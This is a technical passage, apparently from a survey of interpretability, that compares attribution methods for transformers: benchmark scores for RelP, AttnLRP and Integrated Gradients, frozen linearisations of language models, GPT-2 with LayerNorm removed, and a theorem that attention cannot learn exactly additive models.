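Correlation ignores scale, so a method that overstates every MLP effect tenfold can still correlate perfectly within the MLP blocks, but it will rank those blocks too high against the attention heads. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) compared backward rules by how well they rank attention heads and MLP blocks together. It used twelve combinations of task and model from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with models from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. For each ranking, the benchmark kept the top components, replaced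 the others' activations with those from a contrasting prompt, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. The score is the area under the curve of that remaining preference as the share of components kept rises from 0.1% to 100%. A random ranking scores about 0.25, and scores can exceed 1 because a partial model may prefer the right answer more strongly than the full one.

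| Method | Treatment of attention | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times (input minus baseline) | Ordinary gradient | 0.46 |
| RelP | Weights frozen | 0.72 |
| RelP+QK | Ordinary gradient, other RelP rules kept | 0.85 |
| RelP+Shapley | Half rule for products, conserving softmax rule | 0.56 |
| AttnLRP | Half rule for products, ordinary softmax gradient | 1.32 |
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | Ordinary gradient, averaged along the path | 1.30 |

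RelP+Shapley and AttnLRP differ only in their softmax rule, and RelP+Shapley, which conserves relevance, did much worse. Despite its name, it does not compute Shapley values of the model. Its softmax rule divides by the attention score, which can be close to zero, so the cause may be the instability that Achtibat and colleagues warned about. AttnLRP and RelP+QK differ only in the half rule, which raised the average from 0.85 to 1.32. So it helps to stop products from being counted twice, but exact conservation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ranking.

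The scores behind these averages vary widely between models. On the task with the two people, RelP scored 1.11 for Llama but 0.25 for GPT-2 Small, no better than a random ranking. RelP+QK scored 0.41 for Llama and 1.41 for GPT-2 Small. RelP's low score on GPT-2 Small is compatible with the high correlations that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found, because they compared components of one kind at a time. Arora and colleagues found that the methods differ mainly in where they rank the MLP blocks.

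IG's score depends heavily on the number of steps. The benchmark's version with 5 steps scored 0.82, against 1.30 with 10 steps and 1.29 with 30.

Arora and colleagues' own method reached 2.06. It uses gradient descent to learn a score for each component, with masks that keep a randomly chosen number of components. They prove an exact link to IG at the start of training. All scores are then equal, so a mask that keeps a fraction $t$ of the components sets every component to the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the contrasting prompt's activation to its actual one. The gradient with respect to a component's score is $t(1-t)$ times its gradient-times-change attribution at that point, minus the average over components. Averaging over all values of $t$ gives IG with more weight on the middle of the path, apart from an error that shrinks as the number of components grows. Further training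 breaks the link, and they credit that training for the higher scores.

### A frozen network that reproduces the output

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) freezes enough factors to make an entire language model linear. In Llama 3, these are the normalisation divisor, the attention weights and the Swish side of each gate. Golden then computes the frozen model's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs, and multiplies it by the input embeddings. For Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the product reproduced the model's final output vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and $10^{-3}$ in 16-bit arithmetic. The Jacobian of the unfrozen model did not reproduce it. Golden reports similar results for other model families and for a compressed 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

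The small error is what algebra predicts. These models mostly lack biases, so each layer multiplies its input by a matrix whose entries depend on the input. Multiplying the layers together gives

$$f(x) = A(x)\,x.$$

Freezing computes $A$ at the actual input $x^*$, and $A(x^*)\,x^*$ equals $f(x^*)$ by definition. An error of $10^{-6}$, about the size of the rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic, shows that the implementation is correct and that no bias was overlooked. It is not evidence that language models are close to linear.

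The word "locally" in the title could also mislead, because it normally describes an approximation that works near a point, such as the one the ordinary Jacobian gives. The frozen map is exact at $x^*$ but generally has the wrong slope there, because it ignores how $A$ changes with $x$. Golden acknowledges that the match holds only at that input and recomputes the matrix for every prompt. The matrix is also not unique, because one can freeze either factor of a product like $x_1x_2$.

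With a zero baseline, all the methods agree on the frozen map, but IG and baseline Shapley of the original model depend on its outputs at other inputs, where the frozen map is wrong. In the normalisation example, the frozen map at $(3,4)$ is $x_1/5$. At $(3,0)$ it gives 0.6, but the original function gives 1, because removing $x_2$ shortens the vector. The table uses a zero baseline, with $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ added under the square root so that the function is defined at zero.

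| Method | Original function | Frozen map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0.384, −0.384) | (0.6, 0) |
| Occlusion | (0.6, −0.4) | (0.6, 0) |
| Baseline Shapley | (0.8, −0.2) | (0.6, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients | (3.31, −2.71) | (0.6, 0) |

The IG values are large because the slope of the ratio grows as the vector shrinks. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from zero to the input, the slope is about $1/\alpha$ times its final value, so the integral would be infinite without the stabiliser $\varepsilon$. The attributions therefore depend on a constant chosen for numerical safety, and lowering it to $10^{-6}$ changes them to $(3.75, -3.15)$. Almost all of the output's rise from 0 to 0.6 happens in the first hundredth of the path, so a program that starts averaging gradients after that point would get attributions that sum to roughly zero and appear to violate completeness. A baseline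 with a normal length, such as the embedding of another token, usually avoids the problem.

A nonzero baseline $x'$ causes another problem for frozen attributions. Multiplying the frozen matrix $A(x)$ by $x - x'$ gives attributions that sum to $f(x) - A(x)\,x'$, which equals $f(x) - f(x')$ only if $A(x)\,x' = f(x')$. Relevance patching, which uses a second prompt as its baseline, is therefore not guaranteed to be complete, even in a model without biases.

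### Removing LayerNorm instead of freezing it

Another option is to change the model itself so that it has no LayerNorm. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) does this for all four sizes of GPT-2. It replaces the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average computed over a batch of text. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so the paper replaces one layer at a time and trains the model briefly after each replacement. The smallest model needed 300 training steps in total and the largest needed 800.

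On text similar to the training data, the modified models' prediction loss was about 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's. They also became overconfident. For GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The largest model failed badly on a few unusual sequences.

Direct logit attribution became exact when LayerNorm was removed. This method measures how much a component's output contributes to a logit directly, without passing through later components. It multiplies the output by the final weights, with the last LayerNorm's divisor frozen. The result can be checked by occlusion, which subtracts the component's output from the final residual stream and recomputes the logit. In the original GPT-2 Small, the average difference between direct logit attribution and occlusion was 49% of the average effect. It was 58%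 after further training with LayerNorm still in place, and 0% in the model without LayerNorm. The exact match follows from the result for linear models, because a fixed divisor makes the path from the final residual stream to the logits affine.

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. Baroni and colleagues compared it with activation patching on the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small, using 480 prompts about two people and an object. Without LayerNorm, the error grew slightly, with an average change of −0.026 across layers (negative means a larger error) and a standard deviation of 0.082. This surprised them because researchers had considered LayerNorm a main source of the error. The error remained because removing LayerNorm made only the direct path to the logits affine. A change in an early layer also passes through the softmax and GELU of every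 later layer, and a gradient at one point cannot accurately approximate how they respond to a large change.

This result seems to conflict with that of Ali and colleagues, who gained most from freezing the normalisation. The difference in baselines probably explains part of the conflict. The gradient through a normalisation layer doesn't capture changes that only make the vector longer or shorter. Gradient times input implicitly shrinks the vector to zero, so the gradient captures none of that change. Patching replaces the vector with one from a similar prompt, which may have nearly the same length, and then the gradient captures most of the change.

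Baroni and colleagues tested patching on only one model size and one task, but their work suggests that making one component linear is not enough if the others remain nonlinear. RelP, by contrast, also freezes attention and GELU. Exact attributions for the modified GPT-2 explain that model and not the original, as with bias-free image classifiers.

### Transformers and additive models

IG, baseline Shapley and occlusion all agree on additive functions. A natural hope is that a transformer might at least learn to be additive across tokens when the task is additive, for example by giving each word a sentiment score and adding them up. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a standard transformer cannot do this exactly for texts of different lengths. Suppose the target function is

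$$F(t_1, \dots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^n w_i(t_i),$$

where $w_i(t)$ is the score of token $t$ at position $i$, and some token has a nonzero score at the second position or later.

In the proof, the input is that token repeated $n$ times. Without position encodings, every position starts with the same vector. Attention averages identical value vectors with weights that add up to 1, so the result is the same whatever the weights are. Normalisation and MLP blocks treat each position separately, so the positions remain identical after every layer. The model's output therefore does not depend on $n$. But $F$ changes by $w_i(t)$ when the text grows from $i-1$ to $i$ copies, so the two functions cannot be equal.

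The argument fails with position encodings, because the copies are no longer identical. It also fails if every text begins with a special start token, as in many models, because the share of attention on that token falls as the text gets longer, and later layers could compute the number of copies from that share. The theorem also requires the model to handle several lengths. For texts of a fixed length $n$, an attention layer whose query weights are all zero gives every token the weight $1/n$, and the resulting average is additive. The theorem rules out a perfect match under these conditions, but it does not show how far a trained transformer is from being additive.

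Shapley values exist for any value function and always add up to the full change in output. For Shapley values, Leemann and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that the theorem undermines attribution methods based on additive surrogate models. The theorem does rule out agreement between Shapley values and occlusion. If a review consists of the word "good" twice, deleting either copy leaves the output of such a transformer unchanged, so occlusion gives both copies zero. The Shapley value gives each copy half of the difference between the review's score and the score of an empty text.
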